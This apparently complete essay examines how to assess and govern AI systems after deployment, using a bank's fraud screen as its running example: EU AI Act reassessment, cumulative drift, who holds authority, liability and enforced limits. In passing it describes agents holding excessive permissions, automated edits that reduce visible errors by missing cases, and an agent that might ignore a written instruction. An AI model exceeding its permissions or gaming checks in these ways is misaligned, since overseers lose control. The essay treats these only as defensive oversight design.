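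A milder version works better, in which every known change triggers a test but only some trigger a full assessment. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of test cases and rerunning it automatically whenever the firm changes the language model, the prompt templates or the way the system ranks retrieved documents, or makes a major update to the documents. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other physical systems, recommends targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation when a change affects core behaviour or exposure to hazards. Someone must then judge which changes are minor, and the digest was meant to remove the need for that judgement.

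### Reassessing after unforeseen changes

Under the AI Act, much depends on whether the provider planned for the change. An assessor can apply the Act's definition of a substantial modification, in Article 3(23), as a sequence of questions:

1. Did the change happen after the system went on the market or into service?
2. Was it "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment"?
3. Does it affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or modify the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed?

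If the answer to all three is yes, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment. The requirements in the third question cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight (Article 14), accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A retrained model that is noticeably less accurate could therefore qualify, as could a redesigned review screen that makes it harder for staff to intervene.

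Recital 128, in the Act's introductory text, calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, whereas Article 3(23) requires that the change does affect it. The recital, which Ferrario quotes, gives a new operating system as an example. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't override its articles, so a provider has some room to argue that a possible effect is not enough.

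Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release is also not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of periodic retraining within limits the provider defined beforehand, including the expected shifts in performance.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to evaluate whether it still complies. Deployers have their own monitoring duties under Article 26. Without this evidence, nobody could tell whether a planned change had the intended effect.

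These articles would probably not apply to the bank in the example, because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts detecting financial fraud. The bank could still adopt the same tests voluntarily. If it began to use fraud scores to decide who gets a loan, the exemption would not cover that use.

Changes without a clear beginning are the hardest to fit into this scheme. *AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes three cases. Behaviour that the provider anticipated, such as an agent's choice among documented tools, needs no new assessment. Learning after deployment may need one if it was unplanned. With emergent drift, such as when an agent discovers a new way to combine its tools, it is difficult even to say when the change happened.

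The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, treats a software update as creating a new product if the update alters the original functions or performance in an unanticipated way and raises or changes the risk, and the firm then supplies the modified product. Those conditions suit a software patch with a release date, but they don't settle whether an agent becomes a new product after accumulating memory for six months without a release.

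*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends saving an agent's tools, memory and policies at regular intervals, so that investigators can separate ordinary variation from real change. It concludes that providers cannot lawfully put a high-risk agent on the EU market if they cannot trace its drift. The paper appeared in April 2026. The EU has since postponed the relevant duties, so for many systems this conclusion will have practical force only from late 2027.

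The Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, set the new dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives them as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. According to Cooley, the original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Monitoring may be an exception, because Digital Policy Alert, a legislation tracker, lists Article 72 as applicable to some Annex I systems since August 2026. Providers of those systems should check the amended Act before relying on the 2028 date.

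These dates make the definition of a change even more important. According to Orrick, Annex III systems on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Cooley describes the trigger as a significant design change. Either way, a provider that releases a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and then improves it in small steps has a strong incentive to argue that no step was significant.

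The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. That leaves providers of Annex III systems only three months to use them.

US medical-device law has a more developed version of the same idea. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) together with its device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission. FDA guidance divides the plan into three parts:

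- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* explains how it will gather data, retrain, test and release each change, and what results would be good enough.
- The *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and the effect of all the changes together.

An earlier scheme, which Ferrario and Hatherley describe, contained only the allowed changes and the protocol for making them.

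The FDA's approach has an advantage over a list that the provider writes for itself, because an outside reviewer has to accept the plan first. A similar plan for the payment screen might allow monthly retraining on recent payments, but no new data sources. It would name the test set, the largest acceptable rise in missed fraud, and the person who can refuse an update. Much depends on how specific the plan is, because a plan that says only "We will retrain the model to maintain performance" would permit almost any change.

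Akhtyamov's simulation gives some evidence that tests fixed in advance can work. The simulated system screened people and companies, flagging or clearing each one. A regulator then reinterpreted the rule, so the system began to flag too many cases, and a program proposed edits to repair it. An edit passed the test if it significantly reduced the kind of error that had prompted it and turned no more than 0.5% of the correct answers into wrong ones.

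Over 90 runs, 144 of 7,449 proposed edits passed the test, and none of the 144 increased errors on a separate set of past cases. Akhtyamov then replaced the test with a cruder one that accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. The cruder test accepted 309 harmful edits, and in 49 of the 90 runs the system ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

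Simulated analysts reviewed every flag but only 5% of cleared cases, so false alarms were easier to see than missed cases. Flagging less was therefore the quickest way to reduce visible errors. A bank that screens payments has the same problem if customers complain about wrongful holds within the hour but discover fraud weeks later.

The simulation used no language models, and the correct repair was always among the options. The test could also be too strict. It blocked the correct repair in half of the runs in the most difficult setting, and it rejected every edit when the past cases were still labeled with the answers that were correct under the old rule. A plan therefore has to specify who will update the test cases when the law changes.

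Akhtyamov notes that the US guidance on managing model risk, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI. American banks therefore cannot take a rule for agents from their supervisors' guidance.

### Reassessing when behaviour changes

Instead of looking at what the firm altered, an assessor can look at what the system now does differently. *RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of this for two consecutive versions:

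D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a case, g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the two versions' outcomes for it, and D is the share of cases on which those outcomes differ. Suppose the bank runs a day's 50,000 payments through both versions and the outcomes differ on 250, so D is 0.5%. Each payment can only be held or released, so exactly one version is right about each of the 250. If the old version was right about 150 and the new one about 100, the update adds 50 errors a day, which raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points.

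This saves a great deal of work because staff have to investigate only 250 payments to find the difference in errors. D alone doesn't show whether an update made the system better or worse, since a high D may mean that the update corrected many mistakes. *RADE* warns that, for a system that writes answers, D misses a change in content if the type of outcome stays the same.

Measuring behaviour helps most with updates that users cannot see. Ferrario and Hatherley call it *update opacity* when users cannot explain why the same input now produces a different output. In their stroke example, the retrained model is slightly better overall and stays within its approved limits. But it recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms and changes its recommendation in some borderline cases.

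They then imagine that, four days after the update, a doctor who doesn't know about the change keeps under observation a patient who should have been transferred. The provider can show that the system was within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system was introduced, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose measuring several aspects of the system's performance and telling users about an update once the combined difference from the first deployed version exceeds a threshold. The doctors could see a short notice on the triage screen that names the affected patients. They designed the threshold for disclosure, but a regulator could use the same calculation to decide when to reopen an assessment.

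The weakness is that someone has to choose what to measure. A single accuracy figure would have hidden the change for elderly stroke patients. Ferrario and Hatherley acknowledge that there is no unique way to choose the measures or thresholds, so a firm could pick ones that its updates are unlikely to affect. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a stricter check, which replays every stored test case and fails if any of them gets worse by more than a set amount on any measure, even if other results improve. This check still finds only the problems that the stored cases test for.

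Some important changes don't change how the system behaves. If the bank started using fraud scores for lending decisions, the scores would stay the same. A new security hole might not affect any decisions until someone exploits it.

An assessor should therefore combine the rules. The bank logs every change it knows of and runs the tests. An agreed plan lists the changes that may go ahead if they pass. A new purpose always reopens the assessment, and so does a large enough change in behaviour, whatever caused it. This leaves open which earlier version the bank should compare the system with.

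### Twelve small updates

Suppose the provider in the earlier example now updates the model monthly instead of weekly, and each update still raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points. The bank orders a new assessment only if a single update raises the rate by more than 0.25 points, so none of these updates triggers one.

| Version | Error rate | Wrong decisions a day | Change from previous version | Change from approved version |
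|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1.0% | 500 | – | – |
| After update 1 | 1.1% | 550 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| After update 3 | 1.3% | 650 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| After update 10 | 2.0% | 1,000 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| After update 11 | 2.1% | 1,050 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| After update 12 | 2.2% | 1,100 | +0.1 | +1.2 |

By the end of the year, the screen makes more than twice as many mistakes as the version the assessor approved and exceeds the 2% tolerance. A smaller materiality threshold would not fix this by itself. With a threshold of 0.05 points, the provider could make updates of 0.04 points each and exceed the tolerance after 26 of them. If the bank instead applies the same 0.25-point test to the difference from the approved version, the third update fails.

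The 2% limit would also expose the problem if the bank measures the overall error rate properly, but only at the eleventh update, eight months after the comparison with the approved version would.

The larger difference is also much easier to detect. Under the usual statistical conventions (5% significance and 80% power), the bank would need to check about 163,000 randomly chosen payments per version to distinguish an error rate of 1.1% from one of 1.0%, but only about 1,700 per version to distinguish 2.2% from 1.0%. Running the same payments through both versions reduces the work in either case, but a bank that compares only one month with the next may honestly conclude that the error rate isn't changing.

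Real updates are less regular than this, and some improve the system, but there is evidence that small changes can together make a system worse. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), which concerns software that AI repeatedly modifies, cites work by Shukla and colleagues in which language models refined the same code over successive rounds. The average number of security vulnerabilities per sample rose from 2.1 in early rounds to 6.2 by rounds eight to ten.

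The bank should also keep comparing each update with the previous version. Suppose earlier updates reduced the screen's error rate from the approved version's 1.0% to 0.7%, and the next one raises it back to 1.0%. A comparison with the approved version would show no change, but the bank should probably refuse the update because it raises the current error rate by 0.3 percentage points. The monthly comparison with the previous version also shows which update to reverse.

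Akhtyamov's test compares each edit only with the version running at the time. On average, fewer than two edits passed per run, so the simulation provides little evidence about what would happen after dozens had passed. Lonkar's proposal also compares each update with a stable reference version. An update must improve on the current version in at least one respect the firm chose beforehand, and it may not fall more than a fixed amount below the reference version on any capability the firm has decided to protect.

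Neither comparison is much use if the measurement is biased. Lonkar simulated a series of updates, some of them harmful, with an evaluator that overrated them. When the bias was large, a procedure that relied on the evaluator accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 trials. A procedure that first checked the evaluator against a more reliable one accepted no harmful updates. The check needed a lot of data, and with 5,000 cases per sample the procedure rejected between a quarter and a half of the good updates. The experiment was purely statistical and involved no real agents. For the bank, the equivalent precaution is to have staff investigate a random sample of payments, including ones nobody complained about.

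The bank also needs to be able to run the approved version, or at least to have saved that version's decisions on a fixed set of payments. If the provider hosts the model, the contract should specify how long the old version will remain available. Saved decisions are enough to show that the system has changed, but the bank has to run both versions on recent payments to see how the approved one would have handled a new kind of fraud.

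At some point the approved version will be too old to be a sensible standard, and the assessor will want to replace it. This can bring the original problem back, because each new baseline may be slightly worse than the last. Lonkar deals with this by testing every new baseline against the one it replaces and adding up the permitted losses:

largest possible loss = ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K

Here ε is how much worse the running system may be than the current baseline, and each ρ is how much worse a new baseline may be than its predecessor. The sum is valid only if the bank measures errors the same way, on the same mix of payments, throughout, and it holds with the level of confidence that the tests provide. If the bank sets ε and each ρ at 0.25 percentage points, three replacements could take the error rate from 1% to 2%. A fourth could take it to 2.25%, so the assessor should either allow less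 at each step or require a full new assessment before that replacement.

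## Finding out who holds decision authority

A limit on how far updates may worsen the payment screen is only useful if somebody at the bank can refuse an update. Suppose the provider runs the model on its own servers, and the contract lets it change the model whenever it likes. The bank's model committee can vote against a new version, but the new version will screen payments anyway. Once the assessor knows what the system consists of, they should find out who can actually control it.

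### A record of six powers

Decision authority comes down to six powers: setting the system's goal, setting its thresholds, approving changes, granting it access to data and accounts, reversing a decision, and stopping the system. The assessor takes each power separately and asks:

1. Who holds it on paper? Contracts, job descriptions and committee rules usually give the answer.
2. Who last used it, and when?
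3. What log proves that?

It helps to ask the people who work with the system the second question before anyone consults the policy, because staff who have just read the policy tend to recite it. The finished record for the payment screen might look like this.

| Power | Holder on paper | Last use | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Payments board | The board, when it bought the system two years ago | Signed minutes |
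| Set thresholds | Head of fraud | Someone in the fraud team, who lowered the holding score from 90 to 80 in May | An entry under a login that nine people share |
| Approve changes | Model committee | The provider, which released a new version last Tuesday | None at the bank |
| Grant access | Head of IT security | An administrator, who gave an alert-sorting agent a general service account | An access record with no reason stated |
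| Reverse a decision | Payment review team | A reviewer, who released a rent payment this morning | An entry with her name, the time and the payment |
| Stop the system | Chief operating officer | Nobody | None |

On paper the bank holds all six powers, but the assessor can confirm only the power to set the goal and the power to reverse holds. The head of fraud may have approved the threshold change, but the shared login makes it impossible to tell. The reviewer also has no power over payments that the system has already released.

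A bank should rarely have to stop its fraud screen, so the chief operating officer may have the authority to stop it without ever having used it. The assessor can ask for a rehearsal instead. If nobody has ever stopped the system or practised doing so, the officer's authority is only an assumption. Whether the people named could act in time needs to be measured separately.

In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe access and log problems with AI agents that they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents ran under service accounts with far more permissions than any one task required. Auditors reviewing access found permissions that no job role could justify, because the bank-style access system was designed only for employees with defined duties.

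The deployment also logged the agents' use of tools, but nobody could match the log entries to the applicants' cases. An internal audit found this, not a security test. Guda and colleagues now want every logged event to carry a case number, so that an auditor can reconstruct a decision from that number alone. They report only on a single deployment of their own, which is little evidence of how often such faults occur. An assessor can still check for the same fault in an afternoon by picking ten held payments and asking the bank to show the model version, the threshold and anyone who handled the payment in each case.

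Another fault in the same deployment shows how people can lose a power without anyone taking it from them. The owners of one of the firm's verification policies had properly replaced it, but the old version remained in the document store that the agents consulted. The owners' decision had no effect because the agents kept applying the old policy, demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them.

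### A vendor that can change the model

In the payment screen, the provider's right to release new versions also weakens the bank's control over which payments are held, even though the bank's head of fraud sets the holding score. That score is 80. With the current model, 4% of payments score above 80, so the bank holds 2,000 a day. Suppose last Tuesday's version gives slightly higher scores and 5% of payments now exceed 80. The bank then holds 2,500 a day, although nobody has changed the threshold. If the extra 500 are all legitimate payments, wrong decisions double from 500 to 1,000 a day, the most the 2% tolerance allows.

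The head of fraud could raise the holding score to bring the number back down, if someone notices. Effective authority over the threshold therefore requires both knowing that the scores have changed and having permission to respond.

The assessor should read the contract's update clause closely. With only a right to advance notice, the bank knows an update is coming but has no control over it. A right to test a new version first, and to stay on the old one for 90 days if the test goes badly, gives the bank control for those 90 days. A right to terminate the contract gives it little control in the near term if it needs a year to install a replacement.

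*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses two terms for the difference between formal and effective authority. *Role responsibility* covers the duties that an organisation assigns to an operator, and *causal responsibility* is the operator's actual contribution to the outcome. One reason they can differ is that operators may lack the authority to take the actions their role requires.

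An operator's contribution to a decision can fall to zero. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the model to a control room where automated alerts are much more reliable than the operator's own judgement. In the fault scenario it examines, an operator who wants to minimise costs should always follow the alert, so the operator's causal responsibility is zero. The law may still hold that person fully responsible. Real operators are less consistent than the rational one in the model, but a bank can produce the same result with a rule. If its policy requires reviewers to confirm every hold with a score above 95, they have no power to reverse those holds, even if their job descriptions include it.

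### Reviewers who didn't count

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's decision to close the accounts of drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber could name the reviewers and argued that, because members of its risk team had examined the cases, the decisions were not solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualified the reviewers to judge the cases, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

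The drivers won because of what Uber failed to prove, so a remote review team could still count in another case, but the firm should expect to produce evidence of what its reviewers do. The most useful evidence is how often they disagree with the system. Suppose the bank's staff review all 2,000 daily holds and release three payments. If an independent sample shows that a quarter of holds are mistakes, the reviewers should be releasing about 500, so they are hardly using their power to reverse decisions. A low reversal rate would be less worrying if the sample contained very few mistakes.

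### How the law names someone

Legislators have found several ways to decide in advance who is accountable for an automated system, but the person they choose doesn't always have effective authority over it.

The GDPR places responsibility on the *controller*, the person or organisation that determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. Reed and colleagues explain that an AI agent that chooses its own methods does not take over part of this role, because the decision to use the agent is itself a decision about means, and the controller made it. Article 5(2) also requires the controller to demonstrate that it complies, and a controller that can't explain its system will have difficulty doing so.

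According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch tax authority defended its discriminatory scoring of benefit applicants by saying that it had not unlawfully discriminated because no human had personally decided to discriminate. It blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence, saying that whoever deploys a decision system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it. A parliamentary inquiry took the same view. For this exchange, Reed and colleagues cite the regulator's advice on legislation for the victims, which is good evidence of the regulator's position but not a court precedent.

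UK financial regulation goes further and holds named individuals responsible. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes how, under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm divides responsibility for its business among FCA-approved senior managers. Each has a Statement of Responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in the area it covers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the regime prescribes no senior manager responsibility for AI, so each firm decides who is accountable. At the bank, the payment screen might fall under operations, financial crime or technology. The assessor should compare the statements of the managers responsible for these three areas with the six-power record and look for powers that none of them covers.

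On 24 November 2026, the FCA confirmed in its statement on agentic AI that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether the firm built it or a third party supplied it (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). The firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in real time and under stress. A bank that learns about new model versions from customer complaints would struggle to show this.

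A company that calls itself a technology provider still needs the FCA's authorisation if its agents carry out regulated activities, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026). *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) adds that a product that only presents information at first may need authorisation later, as its maker adds functions. Selling a fraud model to a bank probably isn't a regulated activity, though, so the provider in the example would stay outside the FCA's direct reach.

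Customers are starting to use their own AI agents, which raises questions about access that few banks will have had to answer before. In the statement, the FCA also asks firms to consider how they would recognise such an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions at all. Its consumer guidance, as summarised by Business Quarter, describes customers either approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits. For payments made through these agents, the "grant access" row needs a second entry recording how much authority the customer gave the agent.

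The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead settles who is responsible before the system may operate. A vehicle can be authorised to drive itself only if an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, has general responsibility for the way it drives. That company must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of carrying out this responsibility. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, but this protection ends if the vehicle asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. Much of the detail depends on regulations made under the Act.

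Of these schemes, the Automated Vehicles Act comes closest to matching responsibility with effective authority, because it places responsibility on the developer, who can change the driving software, and not on the passenger. If Parliament treated payment screening in the same way, the provider would have to accept responsibility for the model's behaviour before any bank could switch it on. This approach would fit payment screening slightly less well, because a car's developer decides nearly everything about how the car drives, whereas a bank chooses its own threshold, adds its own rules and decides what happens to a customer after a hold.

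### Must the deployer answer for everything?

Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether the deployer should be responsible for everything its system does, or whether responsibility should be divided along the supply chain according to who knew about a risk and could control it.

The case for holding the deployer responsible is largely practical. A customer whose rent payment is late has a contract with the bank and has never heard of the provider. The bank chose the system and saves money by using it. If the bank must pay for every mistake, it has a strong reason to demand notice of updates and test them. Mills suggests that personal accountability may also stop firms from rushing ahead with AI and treating fines as a cost of doing business.

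The bank also can't defend itself well by saying that nobody could have predicted the particular error. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that it would misallocate responsibility to accept developers' claims that harm from an AI agent was unforeseeable because the exact chain of events was novel or obscure. The article concerns personal injury, but the same reasoning applies here. The bank can foresee that an update will eventually hold too many payments, even though it can't know which customers next month's update will affect.

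Fraser and Suzor argue in *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control. In an AI supply chain, often no party has both. For example, the provider of a model used by banks knows the model's weaknesses but not how each bank will use it, while each bank knows its own use but not the weaknesses.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the missing knowledge doesn't reach the deployer. Suppliers keep information confidential for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from the way several suppliers' components interact, so that it appears only when the system is in use, even though each supplier's choices were reasonable. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and Klyman, 2025) adds that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy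 that would let firms isolate a fault and correct it easily.

Wraight reported that only a minority of UK financial firms claim deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto their users, which makes it less effective when those users have no practical control.

The two sides are closer in one respect than they sound. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and add duties for suppliers. They also observe that the deployer's supposedly absolute responsibility is less strict in practice. Regulators tend to be more lenient with firms that followed their guidance, and they find it hard to justify heavy penalties for isolated failures because even good governance can't prevent every one. In effect, deployers owe a duty of "due diligence", which is stricter than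 reasonable care but much less strict than absolute responsibility.

The main disagreement is about whether a deployer can obtain knowledge and control by bargaining with its supplier. The FCA's outsourcing rules offer a precedent. They require a financial firm to ensure that its supplier discloses developments that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that these rules led outsourcing companies to offer special terms for financial firms. They expect AI suppliers to be more reluctant, because promises about an agent are risky when its behaviour is hard to predict. A large bank might get such promises anyway. A small lender that buys a standard product probably won't, so making it fully responsible would change who pays for mistakes but do little to prevent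 them.

Regulators could also supervise suppliers directly. The Treasury can bring a company under the financial regulators' oversight by designating it a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. This oversight would help if a cloud provider went down, but it was not designed for a fraud model that stays online and holds the wrong payments.

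Allocating responsibility by what firms know gives them another reason to monitor as little as possible. Responsibility should therefore depend on what a firm had the power to find out. A bank with a contractual right to test new versions of a system should answer for errors that a test would have revealed, even if it never ran one.

Motor insurance offers a way to combine the two positions. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The bank could compensate every customer whose payment it wrongly held, and then claim against the provider. If Tuesday's update raised errors from 500 a day to 1,000, the provider would reimburse the cost of the extra 500, unless it had given notice that the bank ignored. Customers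 would not need to know anything about the supply chain. The bank and the provider would need a good record of who used which power, and a contract that allows the claim.

The EU AI Act already shifts responsibility when a firm uses one of the six powers. A firm that changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk legally becomes its provider. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that under Article 25(2), as amended in July 2026, the original provider must then cooperate with the firm to help it comply. A bank that started using its fraud scores to decide who gets a loan would take on a provider's duties because it had set a new goal for the system.

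### Accountable managers with too little control

Naming a person in advance does not guarantee that the person can act. Mills sorts financial AI into five levels by what the human does: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The Senior Managers Regime works well at the first three levels, where people still make the decisions. It becomes harder to apply when AI prepares actions for a person to authorise, and harder still at the observer level, where the AI acts within set limits and a person monitors the results. The payment screen is already at that level for the 48,000 payments it releases each day.

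Mills warns that opaque models and drift could make it harder for regulators to identify "a de facto responsible party" for what AI systems do. The same problems could leave the responsible managers without meaningful control.

Those are two problems, and two of the four gaps described by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci help to separate them. As *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises their work, a *culpability gap* means that no one can be blamed, while an *active responsibility gap* means that no one is in a position to prevent the harm. The Senior Managers Regime is good at closing the first kind. If the bank adds "payment screening" to its operations chief's Statement of Responsibilities, the FCA will know whom to hold accountable, but the provider will still be able to change the model.

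The warning may be overstated. No firm that responded to the review wanted to change the accountability model, and Mills considers the regime sound. Future models may be less opaque, and better testing tools could help managers show that they took reasonable steps. However, the firms' support is weak evidence, since a firm has little reason to ask for stricter rules for itself. The firms did ask for clearer guidance on what the reasonable steps are.

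In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of accountability and assurance it expects, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). In July, the Mills Review recommended that the FCA clarify how the regime applies once decisions are distributed across systems, as Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) notes. CMS's *The Mills Review* adds that the review did not try to clarify this itself, and that the coming reforms of the regime are not expected to either. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples reveal little about what the regulator expects.

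Until the guidance is clearer, a senior manager would be sensible to keep the six-power record. Most people would say a manager acted reasonably if they found that the provider could change the model without consent and then negotiated a right to delay updates, but not if they signed the same contract without asking about such changes.

### Blame for the nearest person

Mills worries that a regulator may find nobody to hold responsible, but the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worries that institutions too easily blame the human operator. In a 2019 article, she argues that the operator of an automated system takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers. She introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

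Aviation is one of Elish's main examples. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes her observation that if an autopilot did not malfunction in a way its certification process recognises, the only malfunction left to find is the pilot's. Something similar could happen at the bank. If the screen is within its 2% tolerance, it is officially working, and an investigator who wants to know why a pensioner lost her savings will turn to the employee who handled the alert.

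Some experimental evidence suggests that responsibility doesn't move to the makers when an operator loses control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations. An AI system left some of them all six actions and limited others to four, two or one. The number of options made little difference to how responsible participants considered the AI and its developer. The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, and courts may reason differently.

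Other evidence goes against Elish. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites several studies in which people blamed humans who shared control with a machine. But it also cites one by Zhai and colleagues in which participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when a self-driving vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. So people don't always blame the nearest person, and whom they blame may depend on whether anyone was supposed to be driving.

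Operators are also sometimes at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US accident investigators concluded that the driver had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. They also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and relied on one person to stay alert for hours. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The case fits a weaker version of Elish's argument, in which an organisation with several of the six powers escapes prosecution while a person with only one of them is charged. It does not fit the strongest version, because the driver had some control and misused it.

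The immunity in the Automated Vehicles Act addresses this problem by protecting people from prosecution for driving they did not control. Bank employees have no such protection, and ordinary record-keeping can make their position worse. In the example, the log of reversals has the reviewer's name on every payment she released, but the bank has no record of which engineer altered the model. If fraud losses rise after an update, the reviewer will be the easiest person to find. The bank should therefore store the model version, the threshold and the name of whoever approved each of them in the same entry as her decision. If the provider made a change without the bank's approval, the bank should record that there too.

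## Testing the limits on what the system may do

The bank's staff can look at only a few of the 50,000 payments the screen decides each day. For the rest, the bank depends on limits it set in advance. The assessor has to find out whether each limit would stop the system or only describes how the bank hopes the system will behave.

UK regulators have begun to ask for such limits explicitly. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the FCA's view that AI agents need clear limits to protect consumers. According to Albu, the regulator worries most about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions quickly and on a large scale.

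### Four kinds of limit

A constraint can prohibit an action, cap an amount or a speed, require the system to ask a person, or deny it access to data, tools or accounts. For each constraint, the assessor asks where the bank enforces it, who can edit it, and what record shows that it works. The answers for the payment screen and its alert-sorting agent might look like this.

| Constraint | Where the bank enforces it | Who can edit it | Record that shows it working |
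|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: the agent may not change the holding score | Permissions on the settings database | Head of IT security | A refused attempt in last month's test |
| Speed: no more than 300 holds an hour | Payment software that counts holds | Head of fraud and one other manager | Hourly counts, and a test that tried a 301st hold |
| Asking: a member of staff must agree before the agent closes an account | A sentence in the agent's instructions | Anyone who can edit the instructions | None |
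| Access: the agent may read payment histories but not customers' messages | Permissions on the agent's login | Head of IT security | A list of everything the login opened |

The rule about closing accounts is the weak one, because it works only if the agent, a language model, follows a written instruction. The agent might misread the instruction or give more weight to something it reads later. If the software that closes accounts refused every request without a staff member's approval, the rule would hold even when the agent made these mistakes. An assessor can check whether the bank has such a safeguard by deleting the instruction from a test copy of the system and telling the agent to close an account. If the account closes, the instruction was the only safeguard.

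Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, propose building agents for drug manufacturing so that any attempt to make them take a forbidden action would fail. A formal model of the process, outside the language model, would determine which actions are available at each point. In their example, the language model must grade a fault as minor, major or critical, and it cannot skip this step because it doesn't choose the steps. Software then checks that the answer is one of those three grades and that a critical grade leads to the compulsory notice to the regulator.

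The system can still grade a critical fault as minor, and Rombach and colleagues accept that catching such errors needs separate checks. They are setting out a research agenda and have not tested the design. The same limitation applies to the bank, where software can guarantee that somebody approved the closure of an account but not that there was a good reason to close it.

There are two common ways to make a system ask a person. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a *checkpoint*, where the agent always stops at a fixed step, from *escalation*, where the agent decides when to stop, such as when it has little confidence in an answer. A checkpoint is easy to verify. If the system closed twelve accounts in June, there should be twelve matching approvals. Escalation is harder to verify because there is no record of the questions the agent should have asked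 but didn't, so the assessor has to plant cases that ought to reach a person and count how many do. Escalation is useful for unusual cases that nobody can list beforehand, but closing an account is serious and predictable enough for a checkpoint.

Numerical limits are the easiest to test, but people tend to expect too much of them. The screen holds an average of 83 payments an hour, so a cap of 300 an hour leaves room for busy periods. If an update raised daily holds to 2,500, as in the earlier example, the average would be only 104 an hour and the cap would have no effect. The screen could hold 300 payments every hour, or 7,200 a day, without breaking the rule. An hourly cap protects customers from a sudden malfunction, but the bank also needs a daily cap and has to measure errors to guard against a gradual decline.

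The bank also has to decide what happens to the 301st suspicious payment. If the software releases it, a fraudster could exploit the cap by attacking during a busy hour, so the payment should go to a person.

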